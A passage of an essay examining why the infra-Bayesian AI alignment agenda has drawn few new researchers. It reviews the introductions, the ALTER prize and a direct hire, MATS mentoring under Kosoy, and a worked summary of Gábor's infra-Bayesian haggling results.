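The most specific request came from a reader who found the available summaries too informal and the full series too long. This reader wanted a self-contained paper of 5 to 15 pages that explained the main insight, even if it lost some generality. They pointed out that the logical induction paper is also very technical, but people can get its main idea from a short version or a talk.

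A commenter with a background in mathematics had given up on the posts and said it was hard to tell whether the theory was worth learning without already knowing what it was about. Good pay might therefore matter. The comment suggests one way that unclear writing can keep out people who are able to follow the proofs. A mathematician choosing between research topics needs to see quickly what a theory offers, and will probably choose another topic if that takes weeks.

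Some readers who commented had also retained little. One had "read" four of the posts and still could not say what an inframeasure was. A supporter of the theory answered that an infradistribution is roughly a set of probability distributions with a good update rule, but had forgotten why an agent can't just update every distribution in the set. Kosoy explained that the agent would then abandon its own plans.

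Kosoy also doubted that the update rule was as essential as the supporter thought. Good learning algorithms, which she had only begun to work on, seemed to her more important in practice. She did not yet know which kind of infradistribution the theory would need, so anyone who took the job would have had to explain foundations she was still choosing. Physicalism seemed to favour one kind, and learning algorithms a narrower one.

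### Who got the job

Someone later asked under the advertisement whether it had led to a hire who went on to produce anything. The whole answer was "Yes".

Nobody has publicly named the person Demski found through his advertisement, but Brittany Gelb is the most likely candidate. According to Gelb's page at Rutgers University, she began a doctorate in mathematics there in August 2021 and hoped eventually to do mathematical research on making AI safe and aligned. According to the acknowledgements in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, MIRI, Demski's institute, first commissioned the work, and Gelb then continued it at CORAL. The result closely matches the job Demski described, but MIRI could have commissioned Gelb separately. If it was Gelb he found, more than three years passed between the advertisement and the first instalment in May 2025.

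### The explainers from 2021 to 2023

Adam Shimi had tried to make the theory easier a year before the advertisement. His "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped" (January 2021) gives an overview of the theory and then follows one path through it to Newcomb's problem. Shimi simplified the mathematics by allowing only finitely many outcomes, which makes a measure just a list of numbers and lets readers use linear algebra instead of functional analysis. Even so, he suggested setting aside two hours to a whole afternoon for a careful reading.

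Shimi praised Appel and Kosoy for giving an intuition for every idea in the original posts. He attributed the difficulty to the complexity of the theory and its unstated links to earlier research, rather than to bad explanation. But he had an advantage over most readers, because both authors had answered all his questions.

The AXRP interview with Kosoy followed in March 2021. Its host, Daniel Filan, hoped it would make the series more digestible, as context for the posts rather than a replacement. An interviewer can stop the speaker as soon as a term needs explaining. When Kosoy mentioned embedded agency, for example, Filan asked what it was, and she explained that it concerns agents that are part of the physical world. One person who answered Demski's advertisement thought the interview was the first thing on the subject they had not given up on. AXRP's episode 14 (2022), on physicalism,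 still began with the basics of infra-Bayesianism.

In *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), Jan Kirchner set out to explain part of the theory using pictures and high-school mathematics. In his example, someone looking for a phone in a dark room sees a blinking red light. Two bell curves represent two beliefs about where the phone is, and Kirchner applied the infra-Bayesian update rule to both. When he set the payoff in the ruled-out branches to 0, the result looked much like ordinary Bayesian updating. When he set it to 1, the curve that had poorly predicted the light rose sharply. He concluded that a very cautious agent never discards its alternative hypothesis.

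Kirchner's explanation seems to get the direction wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier example of updating, that distribution A gave the evidence a probability of 0.5 and distribution B gave it only 0.01. If the ruled-out branches pay 1, the stored value b is 0.5 for A and 0.99 for B. After rescaling, every act is worth at least 0.98 under B, so B is almost never the worst case and the agent nearly ignores it. Kirchner treated b as extra belief in B, when it is only the value of branches that did not happen. He said that he had read the motivation for this step at least twice without understanding even the first part, and that he thought his understanding was still superficial. His post suggests that an explanation can be easy to read and still leave people with the wrong idea.

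Thomas Larsen's distillation appeared later in May 2022 and used simpler examples. In one, the world consists of two bits. An agent considers only the states (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) possible, but the true state is (1, 1). When it sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0. Larsen used this to explain why realizability matters, then introduced convex sets, the maximin rule and the Nirvana trick. A reader asked which environments belong in the set, since an agent that included all of them would do "some crazy things". Larsen answered the question but added that the general framework was very complicated and that he had only tried to motivate the basic ideas.

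The Infra-Exercises came out in September 2022, followed the same month by a beginner-friendly video series by Jack Parker and Connall Garrod. The videos have 140 points on LessWrong, more than any other introduction to the theory.

Three more introductions came out in 2023. David Matolcsi wrote a nine-minute explanation with almost no technical content. The forum user Lorxus wrote "Untangling Infrabayesianism", a 28-page document with about 12,000 words and a great deal of mathematics. Lorxus thought the original notation was often unclear or missing, so "Untangling" uses its own and ends with a dictionary between the two. A bounty for explaining the theory in the language of game theory had closed a few months earlier, and Lorxus described the document as the kind of first draft that might have been enough for a minimal entry.

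Readers of "Untangling" who lacked the background still got stuck. One knew some linear algebra but no measure theory, and asked whether the heavy mathematics was necessary. A companion piece, *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (2023), aimed at the level of a high-school probability class and included simple practice calculations. It was posted about 80% finished, with some of the answers missing.

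### Exercises and prose

The Infra-Exercises and Gelb's *Fundamentals* are the most substantial teaching texts. Appel wanted readers of the exercises to invent most of the basic theory themselves, whereas Gelb explains why the theory needs each new object before defining it.

The exercise sheet begins with functions of one variable. Readers first show that a concave function (one whose graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points) equals, at each point, the lowest of the straight lines lying on or above it. They then add conditions, such as requiring that the function never decrease, and show that the lines must satisfy them too. Finally, they replace the numbers on the horizontal axis with acts, and the straight lines with pairs (m, b).

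The earlier example with A and B helps to show why this works. After the evidence "E1 or E2", an act that pays x in either case has the value

min(0.5x + 0.25, 0.01x + 0.495)

On a graph, these are two straight lines that cross at x = 0.5, and the agent always uses the lower one. Each slope is a weight from m and each intercept is a value b. By the end of the sheet, readers have proved that any way of valuing acts that meets a few conditions, including concavity, amounts to taking the worst case over a set of such pairs. One reader who posted solutions ended with "Oh hey, worst case selection!" Readers thus derive the maximin rule, which most introductions have to persuade them to accept, although they may still wonder why the value of acts should be concave.

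Some readers responded to Diffractor and colleagues' post with real mathematics. One found a short proof that handled four properties at once, where the exercise sheet treated them separately, and asked which other properties it would work for. Another published a complete set of solutions on a blog. But a third warned that people without a mathematical background might get hopelessly stuck or wrongly think they had proved something. Someone also asked for a list of open, tractable problems, the obvious next step for a reader who has finished the exercises.

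Gelb's method requires less work from readers at the start. The first part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* explains the problem with Bayesian agents before introducing any infra-Bayesian mathematics, and the series covers nothing more general than credal sets until its last part. Readers can skip the longer proofs, which are in separate posts. LessWrong estimates that the five main parts take 79 minutes to read, compared with 82 minutes for the first three posts of the 2020 series, plus 153 minutes for proofs. Studying the mathematics would take much longer, so these estimates are only a rough comparison of length.

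A commenter on Gelb's first part called it the best explanation of the subject they had seen. In comments on the third part, readers corrected errors in the mathematics and asked why an agent should have ordinary probabilities over laws but consider the worst case within each law. Kosoy gave several reasons, including that this kind of prior lets an agent give less weight to its regret under complicated hypotheses, which it should expect to take longer to learn. Such questions suggest that at least a few readers understood the definitions well enough to challenge them.

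Appel thought that people learn and remember more by working through problems than by slogging through the old posts, but admitted that the exercises contained little motivation or philosophy. The exercises suit people who have already decided to learn the theory, and Gelb's prose can help people make that decision. Demski had already decided to learn it but lacked the fluency to use the ideas in his own work, and practice might have helped him more with that than better prose.

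The exercises existed long before most people could see them. Appel had not worked out how difficult each one was, and useful feedback required someone to work through the whole set, which few people did, so Appel kept sending private links to whoever asked. Releasing the exercises one at a time for a group to solve together seemed better than publishing them all at once, but this slowed their release. Parker, Garrod and Larsen eventually polished the first sheet, adding definitions, proof sketches and commentary, and Viktoria Malyasova was among those who tested it.

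The sheet was part of a plan for a "living textbook", which Appel described in the same review of the 2020 posts. The textbook would explain everything from scratch and change as the theory did, so that newcomers could quickly reach current research. When a reader who was putting together a curriculum asked for a public version, Appel recommended the exercises, which were in effect the textbook's exercise section, and promised more sheets, unpolished if necessary. LessWrong's list runs to December 2025 and includes neither a textbook nor a second sheet, so the first sheet is apparently the only part of the textbook that came out.

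Writing this kind of material takes longer than people expect. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* (2025) reports that writing research guides for the tracks of a five-week alignment programme required a great deal of preliminary reading and mathematics, even for the more technical members of the team, and that this helped delay the start. About half of the 298 applicants had PhDs, but only about 15 applicants took part. The organiser planned to begin next time with a reading list and links to existing material, including Gelb's sequence and the Infra-Exercises.

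### Did better writing bring people in?

Newcomers had at least ten introductions by the end of 2025, but a year later CORAL still has only two known members. If unclear writing were the main obstacle, some readers of these introductions should have become researchers.

The people who wrote the introductions are a useful test of this view, since the original posts had not stopped them from learning the theory. LessWrong lists no later research on it by Shimi, Kirchner or Larsen. Matolcsi had published a long and mostly critical review of it before writing his introduction. Malyasova and Lorxus came closer to contributing. Malyasova posted some mathematics on population games six months after the exercises came out, and Lorxus entered a prize for research on the agenda two months after "Untangling". Both had worked through the mathematics in detail, but two people are too few to show that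 this was why they went further. Some of the others may never have wanted to do research on the theory, but understanding it well enough to explain it was clearly not sufficient to make someone join.

Defenders of Demski's view can reply that nearly all the introductions stop at the basics. Kirchner covered one update rule, and the exercises build up to one theorem. For the alignment protocol, the list has a five-minute distillation by Martín Soto from 2022, when the protocol was still called PreDCA. A newcomer therefore had many explanations of why agents should use sets of distributions, but had to learn most of the later theory from Kosoy's own posts. This explains well why people might understand the theory's purpose and never contribute to it, but it doesn't explain why so few people who learned the basics went on to write the missing explanations.

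The theory also changed while people were trying to explain it. Appel at first saw the Nirvana trick as a "weird hack that happens to work", but later found that it followed directly from a more elegant version of the mathematics. When a reader asked Lorxus for a simpler explanation to go with "Untangling", Lorxus doubted that it still made sense because the foundations had changed so much. But credal sets and the maximin rule, which most of the introductions taught, remained part of the theory, so the changes probably did more harm to readers trying to catch up with the latest research than to beginners.

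The best defence of Demski's view is that a good introduction may have only just become available. Gelb posted the fifth part on 3 December 2025. A mathematician who read it that week would have had one year to study physicalism, find a problem and solve it, probably alongside another job. The lack of new contributors in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the view. The evidence will be much stronger if there are still none by 2028.

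Gelb or CORAL could get better evidence sooner by asking readers how far they got and why they stopped. If most readers who know the necessary mathematics give up partway through the definitions, the writing is still a problem. If they finish all five parts, solve the exercises and then choose to work on something else, clearer writing will not keep them. A small trial could also test for the fluency that Demski lacked by giving some mathematicians the 2020 posts and others Gelb's sequence, then asking both groups to apply the theory to a problem that neither text covers.

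The most convincing evidence for Demski's view would be new results from people who learned the theory from these texts, without mentoring from Kosoy or Appel. In 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agents, which could be an early example if the team learned the theory this way.

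## The view that prizes can find people who need little guidance

In September 2022, ALTER offered $50,000 for the best new mathematical contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda. Entrants would learn the theory from the published posts and prove something new on their own. Kosoy hoped to hire whoever succeeded.

The case for such a prize is that a founder has little time. Supervising someone takes Kosoy away from her own theorems, so the most useful recruit is someone who can already find a problem and solve it alone. A mathematician's publications show what they can prove in their own field, often on a problem that a supervisor suggested, but not whether they can learn a new theory from forum posts and see which of its open questions matter. A prize tests that directly. In ALTER's announcement, Kosoy listed "identifying researchers that can work with minimal guidance" among the advantages,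 and said that hiring such people was her main reason for running the prize.

### What an entrant had to do

Entrants had just over a year, until 1 October 2023, to submit a paper or a forum post, and they could publish the same work elsewhere. Kosoy would pick three finalists, and four judges chosen by ALTER (Kosoy, Appel, Adam Shimi and Daniel Filan) would each score them from 0 to 4. The highest-scoring entry would win only if it had at least 12 of the 16 possible points, and there were no smaller prizes.

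There were eight eligible topics:

- the properties of a definition of intelligence based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of computer programs
- models of how an AI could learn values, built on that definition
- any of the open directions in Kosoy's post on infra-Bayesian physicalism
- infra-Bayesian logic, especially its use in reinforcement learning
- learning agents in population games, and whether infra-Bayesianism helps when an agent's hypotheses leave out the other players' real strategies
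- conjectures linking superrationality (cooperating because similar reasoners will choose alike) to an idea of equilibrium modelled on thermodynamics
- infra-Bayesian agents that can run programs while they learn
- reinforcement learning with traps, for example by starting from a policy already known to be safe

An entry had to contain either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or a new and unexpected definition with many natural properties. Kosoy listed earlier results that would have qualified when they were new, including the central definition of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a definition from the 2020 series, and theorems about forecasting with incomplete models and about rewards that an agent can't perceive. All of them came from Kosoy or Appel, so a newcomer had to match the results on which the agenda rests. That standard is reasonable for choosing an equal, but because there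 were no smaller awards, the prize offered nothing to someone who might have reached that level after another year of work.

Kosoy promised no mentorship, but she expected to have time to comment on well-written research proposals, and she and Appel often answered technical questions on a chat server. ALTER would consider the winner for a research job without guaranteeing one. The rules barred the judges and ALTER's employees, so neither Appel nor the mathematician ALTER had hired a few months earlier could enter.

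### One entry

A reader later asked under the announcement whether anyone had entered, and was told that the only submission was not good enough to win. ALTER therefore kept the money and hired nobody through the prize.

LessWrong lists "My submission to the ALTER Prize", which Lorxus posted on 30 September 2023, the last day for entries. This must have been the only submission. Two months earlier, Lorxus had posted "Untangling" and welcomed job offers along with comments on it. The prize thus reached a mathematician who had worked hard to learn the theory. The rules kept the scores private, so the entry may have fallen short by a little or a lot. If it fell just short, Lorxus would have been a good candidate for a few months of guidance.

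The difficulty of the task probably mattered more to the low turnout than fear of strong rivals. One reader was excited about the prize but felt "far from good enough" to contribute. Fear of rivals is a poor explanation because ALTER told a reader while the prize was open that nobody had entered yet.

The agenda gained researchers around this time. At the end of 2023, ALTER reported that a separate American programme for mathematical alignment research had hired Gergely Szucs, and by mid-2024 ALTER (2024) reported that the programme had also hired Appel. Neither needed a prize to become known to Kosoy. Appel had worked with her for years, and Szucs had posted work from a MATS research sprint in February 2023.

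ALTER had also invited people interested in mathematical alignment to add their names to a list, and well over 100 did, far more than entered the competition. Many of them may have preferred other agendas or lacked the background for this one, but the terms of the prize also help explain the difference.

### The odds for an entrant

Suppose an entrant has a probability p of winning and spends h hours on the entry, including the time needed to learn the theory. Their expected pay per hour is

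50,000 × p / h

The table gives this figure in dollars for some possible values. The chances and hours are illustrative, since nobody could have known the real ones.

| Chance of winning | 250 hours | 500 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $10 | $5 |
| 25% | $50 | $25 | $12.50 |
| 50% | $100 | $50 | $25 |

The job that ALTER advertised in April 2022 paid $60,000 to $180,000 a year, or about $30 to $90 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. An entrant who needed 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, would have needed a 30% chance of winning to match the bottom of that range in expected hourly pay and a 90% chance to match the top. An entrant who needed 1,000 hours would have earned only $50 an hour even if certain to win.

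The chance of a job made winning worth more than the prize money alone. If the job was worth $60,000 more to an entrant than their next best option, and a winner had a 50% chance of getting it, winning was worth $80,000 in total. An entrant who had a 25% chance of winning and worked 500 hours could then expect $40 an hour instead of $25. But for an established mathematician, the job might have been worth no more than the one they already had.

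These averages also leave out the risk. Three out of four people with a 25% chance would have received nothing for their three months of work. That deters anyone who lives on a salary and anyone who can't tell how good their chances are, which probably includes most newcomers to a theory so few people understand. The prize suited people with savings, or a doctoral student whose thesis overlapped with one of the eight topics and who could have submitted a chapter with little extra work. Having savings is unrelated to needing little guidance, so the prize would have missed many people who could have worked alone.

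Six months earlier, a reader of Abram Demski's advertisement had made much the same objection to a bounty for explaining the theory. The objection is stronger for theorems, because a mathematician can spend three months on a conjecture and then find out that it is false, while someone writing an explanation for that long will almost certainly have something to show for it.

### Hiring a mathematician directly

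A salary moves the risk from the recruit to the employer. ALTER's *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* (2022) offered a full-time job that people could do from almost anywhere. Candidates needed to have proved non-trivial original theorems, and Kosoy expected most of them to have a PhD in mathematics, theoretical computer science or theoretical physics. The researcher could choose any of ten open problems, or a different one if Kosoy thought it important enough, and had to achieve results "with minimal or no guidance". So Kosoy was looking for the same kind of person she later sought with the prize.

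Such a person might be hard to recruit. When a commenter asked whom she would choose if she could have anyone, Kosoy suggested Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis, two leading theorists of learning and computation. Another commenter doubted that either would give up tenure and excellent graduate students for this salary, but thought they might pass some of the problems on to those students. Someone else suggested hiring a leading academic part-time, since the right researcher might achieve more in a few hours a week than the wrong one would full-time.

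One person who was keen to apply had a bachelor's degree in mathematics and was still working on a master's in computer science. Another had a master's but no publications. ALTER replied that it wanted someone "already able to contribute at a very high level", but offered to talk separately about financial support or training for people who were not yet at that level.

ALTER still filled the post quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 221* shared the advertisement with the blog's large readership. Less than eight weeks after the advertisement first appeared, Manheim (2022) announced in *ALTER Israel* that ALTER had hired a researcher for the agenda. A secure salary thus attracted a suitable mathematician in two months, compared with one entry in a year for the prize.

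The money for the appointment came from a fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. In its review of 2022, ALTER was excited about the mathematician's potential progress but was still looking for other funding for the work. Six months later, ALTER (2023) described its first hire for the agenda as "not as successful as hoped". Kosoy planned to interact more with future hires, give them more guidance, and hire people only once she understood what specifically they intended to work on.

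One appointment that lost its funding within months can't show whether mathematicians in general can work on the agenda alone. But Kosoy knew the details, and her plan to give more guidance suggests she thought too little guidance had been part of the problem. The prize had about three months left to run, and its terms still promised entrants no guidance.

### Two cheaper prizes

A much smaller prize had already helped the agenda. In 2018, Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize for the essay that first set out her programme. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, funded the round, which had 12 entrants. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who awarded the prize, found the essay much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic. They especially valued its explanation of why Kosoy was working on these problems, because it was concrete enough for others to disagree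 with productively.

Kosoy later said that without the prize she would probably not have written the essay, or would have written it much later. She is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but an essay seemed suitable for this prize. In hindsight, she thought it had been worth writing whether or not it won. So the $7,500 prize probably got the agenda's founding document written years before anyone else might have written one. This worked because Kosoy already had the ideas and only needed a reason to write them down. The same essay would probably not have qualified for the ALTER prize.

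Alexander Turner, the other winner of that round, is better evidence that prizes can find new people. He received $2,500 for two posts on how to stop an AI from causing side effects. He was then a student researching the design of molecules, and he worked on his ideas while walking, in the shower and in dull classes. But his problem needed far less preparation than infra-Bayesianism does. He had the core idea for the first post within an hour of thinking about the subject, although he then spent 5 to 10 hours a week on it for a few months. The second post took him about 13 hours. He also used the first idea in an application to a research centre and in a statistics project, so he would have benefited from the work even without the prize.

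The organisers closed the prize after four rounds because fewer people were taking part each time. One organiser said that people usually won't work for a chance of money unless the sum is enormous. A participant suggested that many early entrants had given up once they saw how polished the winning entries were. By the end of the discussion, more than three years before ALTER announced its prize, the same organiser had come to think that beginners need small, steady rewards, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might work better than a competition.

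Wentworth's *$500 Bounty/Contest* (2023) asked only for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, suspected that the theory was mostly ordinary game theory in unnecessarily abstract language. In his version, Murphy, the imagined opponent in the maximin rule, is the other player in a game, and the set of environments is convex because Murphy can choose between environments at random. Wentworth wanted someone to translate the theory's main definitions and results into game-theoretic terms and to point out where game theorists had already proved the same results.

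He gave entrants about five weeks and admitted that $500 would probably not fully pay for the effort. To set a minimum standard, he wrote three paragraphs of the translation himself and counted them as an entry, so entrants had to add something to them to be paid. While the contest was open, someone who had looked closely at the theory told him it might not be very insightful, and he began to expect that it would reduce to game theory. Kosoy had told him in person that the game-theoretic view basically works.

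Other people added $980 to the pool. According to Wentworth's *Result Of The Bounty/Contest To Explain Infra-Bayes* (2023), no entry did exactly what he had asked for. He still paid 75% of the money, or about $1,110, to David Matolcsi for the very non-technical explanation that appeared that April. Wentworth thought it was the best conceptual account of the theory so far, and the only introduction that presented the ideas in a significantly different way from the original. Its main shortcoming was that it didn't connect any of the ideas to the mathematics.

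Matolcsi could write his entry with fairly little work because he had already studied the theory. Most of it was a shorter version of a more technical post he had published two months earlier. If we assume, again only as an illustration, that he spent 20 hours on it and had an even chance of winning $1,110, his expected pay was about $28 an hour. That is close to the $25 an hour for someone who spent 500 hours on the ALTER prize with a 25% chance of winning. But Matolcsi risked only a few days of unpaid work, while the other entrant risked three months.

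### Buying explanations and finding collaborators

These few contests suggest that prizes are better at producing explanations than at finding collaborators. Kosoy and Matolcsi both won money for writing down what they already knew, and readers could benefit from the result whatever the author did next. Wentworth could also pay three-quarters of the prize money for a piece that did only part of what he wanted. A prize meant to find a collaborator succeeds only if someone first trains themselves at their own expense and then stays. LessWrong lists no later research by Matolcsi on the theory.

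In 2025 ALTER and the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence announced a different kind of prize, an annual award for AI safety research done in Israel. It is meant to encourage such research and make it more visible, and it had a winner by mid-2026. Entrants can submit work on their own topics, so entering is much less demanding than learning Kosoy's theory and proving a theorem in it.

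The $50,000 could also have paid for ten trials of 100 hours each, at $50 an hour, for people whose research proposals Kosoy found promising. She had already offered to comment on proposals, and reading them would have shown her how well each person could choose a problem. Some of the trials would have led nowhere, and all would have taken some of her time. But people who depend on a salary could have afforded to take part, and Kosoy would have learned something about ten possible collaborators instead of one.

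## The view that successors have to be trained by the founder

A mathematician who reads every post on infra-Bayesianism will see the definitions that Kosoy and Appel kept, but few of those they tried and dropped. Someone choosing a new problem needs a sense of both, because they have to guess which definitions will lead to good theorems and notice early when one won't. On this view, people learn to do that by showing unfinished work to someone who already knows how, and the agenda has few contributors because Kosoy has trained few people.

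MATS calls this ability taste, which its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme describes as good judgement about research direction, including which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test and when to give up on a line of work. It is one of three things the fellowship aims to develop in its scholars, along with technical depth and broad knowledge of the field.

A forum exchange from the agenda's early years shows a kind of correction that a text cannot give. One reader described an elaborate way to reason about what would follow if a false statement of arithmetic were true. It treated every arithmetical expression as a point in an infinite network and assigned each one a spread of possible values. Another reader replied, "You've explained the system. But what's the motivation behind this?" The first reader could have learned the techniques for building such a system from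 a textbook, but only someone who had read about this particular system could ask what motivated it.

The agenda's hiring record also fits this view. Appel and Gergely Szucs both got jobs working on the agenda after long contact with Kosoy. ALTER's first hire and its prize both came with little or no guidance and had disappointing results. But the people involved also differed in ability, background and interest in the theory, so the comparison can't show how much the guidance mattered.

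### Three mentees who left

The exchange about arithmetic took place under *Offer of collaboration and/or mentorship*, the post that began Kosoy's first known attempt at mentoring. She was then the only person working on the agenda. She set aside about four hours a week for mentoring, and said that people who worked on her own problems might get much more of her time. Sixteen people wrote to her. She accepted three, and each dropped out after a few months.

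Kosoy was not sure why all three mentees left. She wrote that she might be a poor mentor or have chosen the wrong candidates, that there might have been no suitable ones, or that it might have been bad luck. Bad luck is a reasonable explanation with so few people. If each mentee had a one-in-four chance of staying, there was a 42% chance that all three would leave. By then Kosoy was working with a collaborator, presumably Appel, who had come to her in a different way.

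### How the MATS stream worked

When Kosoy began mentoring at MATS, she selected people more strictly. Applicants to her stream had to solve several mathematical problems. One person who looked at the problems saw tedious proofs for two, had no method for a third, and wondered what skill they tested. Other MATS mentors also set hard tasks, and in the winter of 2023–24 they accepted between 2.6% and 33% of applicants. The organisers preferred to risk rejecting a strong applicant rather than admitting a weak one, because they regarded mentors' time as the main limit.

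According to *Agent Foundations*, the MATS page advertising the stream, ideal candidates had already proved difficult original theorems and made a vague mathematical idea rigorous. They could also find earlier research and fill gaps in their own knowledge. They needed a background in the theory of computation, probability, topology and functional analysis, and experience of academic writing. These requirements are close to those ALTER had set for the mathematician it hired in 2022, so Kosoy was not using MATS to train beginners.

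It was unlikely to have many such people. Only 10% of the scholars in the winter of 2023–24 had a PhD, and 52% of the final presentations were about interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained models.

Scholars joined a one-hour group video call with Kosoy each week. Between calls, they could write to her in a shared Slack workspace, where she usually replied within a day or two. She also gave detailed comments on drafts. Scholars could learn most about research judgement from these comments, because a comment could be about a definition they had just chosen or a result they thought worth proving.

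The projects were fairly modest. In 2025 Kosoy linked to five projects by her past scholars as models for a new mentorship programme, which she later cancelled for lack of money. A typical participant would choose an idea from her list and explain it in more detail or more rigorously than anyone had before, perhaps proving basic results that later work would need. This teaches people to turn an informal idea into mathematics, but gives them less practice at choosing a problem because Kosoy has already chosen the ideas on the list.

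Scholars were paid while they learned the theory, whereas entrants to ALTER's prize had to learn it at their own expense. For the winter of 2023–24, MATS and a partner organisation set the stipend at $4,800 a month, or about $30 an hour. The research phase lasted about ten weeks, which means scholars had roughly ten hours of group calls with Kosoy, plus her written comments. Across all of MATS that winter, the median scholar reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week.

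### Two winters under five names

Kosoy mentored at MATS in two winters, although the different names for them can make it look like more.

| When | Names in use | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to early 2023 | Winter 2022, Winter 2022–23 | 58 scholars, 17 mentors |
| January to March 2024 | Winter 2023, Winter 2023–24, Winter 2024 | 63 scholars, 23 mentors |

*SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* lists Kosoy among the mentors for the programme that MATS now calls Winter 2022–23. In October 2023 she advertised a stream in "Winter 2023", which she had joined too late to be included in the original announcement. MATS described her as a returning mentor in its retrospective on that programme. In October 2024 she published video lectures that she had given to her "Winter 2024" scholars. These must have been the scholars from the stream she advertised in 2023, because the next winter's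 programme had not yet begun.

The number of scholars in Kosoy's stream is uncertain. There were on average 3.4 scholars per mentor in the earlier winter and 2.7 in the later one, so if she had the average number both times, she had about six in total. In one place, though, the retrospective gives the number of mentors as 20, which would raise the later average to about 3.2.

### What one scholar produced

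Hanna Gábor's project is a good example of this kind of training. In *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (Gábor, 2024), she expanded a draft by Kosoy about how two learning agents might come to cooperate without a prior agreement.

If two agents are equally complex, neither can generally represent everything the other might do, which is the problem of realizability again. Gábor therefore used infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which can leave some of the other agent's behaviour unspecified.

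Gábor's main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every round, each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Each agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the other player. A hypothesis is a small machine with a fixed number of states. For each state and each move by the agent, it lists the moves that the other player might make. One hypothesis is that the other player copies the agent's last move. Another allows any move at any time. Nothing can refute this hypothesis, and it guarantees a payoff of 1, because an agent that always defects never gets less.

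The agent then follows a simple procedure:

1. Keep the hypotheses that fit everything seen so far.
2. Among these, find the ones that promise the highest guaranteed payoff.
3. Pick one of them at random, according to its prior probability.
4. Play the best policy for that hypothesis until something happens that it ruled out, then go back to step 1.

Both agents begin by asking for too much. If the other player always cooperated, an agent could get 3 per round by always defecting. Both agents start with this hypothesis, so both defect and both hypotheses fail at once. An agent might next try the hypothesis that the other player will keep cooperating as long as the agent cooperates in every third round. It would then expect an average of (3 + 3 + 2)/3, or about 2.67. If both agents demand this much, both again get less than they expected. Their demands keep falling until they are compatible,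 for example at 2 each, which is why Gábor and Kosoy call the process haggling.

Even when both agents are willing to accept 2, they have to start cooperating at the same time. Gábor deals with this using password hypotheses, such as "if I defect, cooperate and defect again, the other player will then cooperate for as long as I do". Suppose Alice is trying a three-move password and Bob a five-move one. Alice expects Bob to cooperate from the fourth round. If his password has him defect in that round, she drops her hypothesis and tries another. If they finish their passwords together, both start cooperating and neither has a reason to stop. With two possible moves there are 2ⁿ passwords of length n, so agents with long lists get many chances to finish together.

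Gábor proved a guarantee for a single agent. Let V(h) be the highest payoff that the agent can guarantee itself if hypothesis h is true. If h is on its list and is in fact true, a very patient agent will get at least about V(h), whatever the other players do. Since nothing can refute a true hypothesis, h always stays on the list, and any hypothesis that the agent follows instead must promise at least as much. The agent can fall short only in the limited time that it wastes on hypotheses that turn out to be false. The proof in the appendix to *Infra-Bayesian haggling* bounds this shortfall by

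3(1 − γ)|H|N²R

where γ is the discount, |H| is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them, and R is the largest difference between two rewards. The agent must also always be able to get back to the starting state of each hypothesis, which rules out traps.

A small example shows how patient the agent has to be. With 100 hypotheses of up to five states each, and rewards between 0 and 3, the shortfall is at most 22,500(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9999, this bound is 2.25, which guarantees almost nothing when the highest reward is 3. If γ is 0.999999, the bound is about 0.02.

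The claims about cooperation are conjectures. For two players, Gábor expected that either play would settle close to a Pareto-efficient outcome, where neither player could do better without the other doing worse, or one player would end up with the minimum it could guarantee itself while the other did as well as it could given that.

With three players, the haggling can make everyone worse off on average. In one of Gábor's examples, each player names a partner. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing. If no two match, everyone gets 1/3. The agents all hold out for 5/12 until two of them match. A player equally likely to be any of the three can therefore expect 2/3 × 5/12, or about 0.28, which is less than the 1/3 each would get if no two matched.

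Kosoy later reviewed the post, disclosing that she had guided it and that it was based on her own work. She considered it a potentially important step towards understanding how several agents interact, but noted that "there is not even a rigorous conjecture at present". For example, Gábor's conjecture about games with a single best outcome requires the password lengths to vary "enough", with no definition of how much that is.

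Gábor's post contains precise definitions, a proof and some examples where the approach fails, so it is real research. But Kosoy supplied the problem and the basic method, so Gábor did not have to choose a problem herself. The post also makes the next newcomer's work easier, and Gábor recommended it especially to people looking for a research direction in this area.

### What became of the scholars

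In October 2023 Kosoy wrote that one scholar from the Winter 2022 cohort now had a long-term position working on the agenda. The scholar was almost certainly Szucs, whom an American programme had hired by the end of that year.

Kosoy also linked to three examples of that cohort's work and said the most impressive work was still unpublished. According to the list on LessWrong, three people other than Kosoy posted new mathematics related to the theory in February and March 2023: Szucs, David Matolcsi and Viktoria Malyasova. They are probably the scholars whose work she linked to.

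| Person | Cohort | Posts on the theory | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely Szucs | 2022–23 | Quantum logic (February 2023), infra-Bayesian logic (July 2023), quantum mechanics (February 2024) | Worked on the agenda until 2025, then left the field |
| David Matolcsi | Probably 2022–23 | Performance guarantees and a critical review (February 2023), an introduction and a further objection (April 2023) | No later posts on the theory |
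| Viktoria Malyasova | Probably 2022–23 | Population games (March 2023) | No later posts on the theory |
| Hanna Gábor | 2023–24 | Haggling (May 2024) | No later posts on the theory |

One of these four people went on to work on the agenda for a substantial time. If Kosoy really had about six scholars and none of the others continued, the share was about one in six. Adding the three early mentees to the four scholars makes it one in seven. By late 2026, apparently none of them still worked on the agenda, since Szucs had left.

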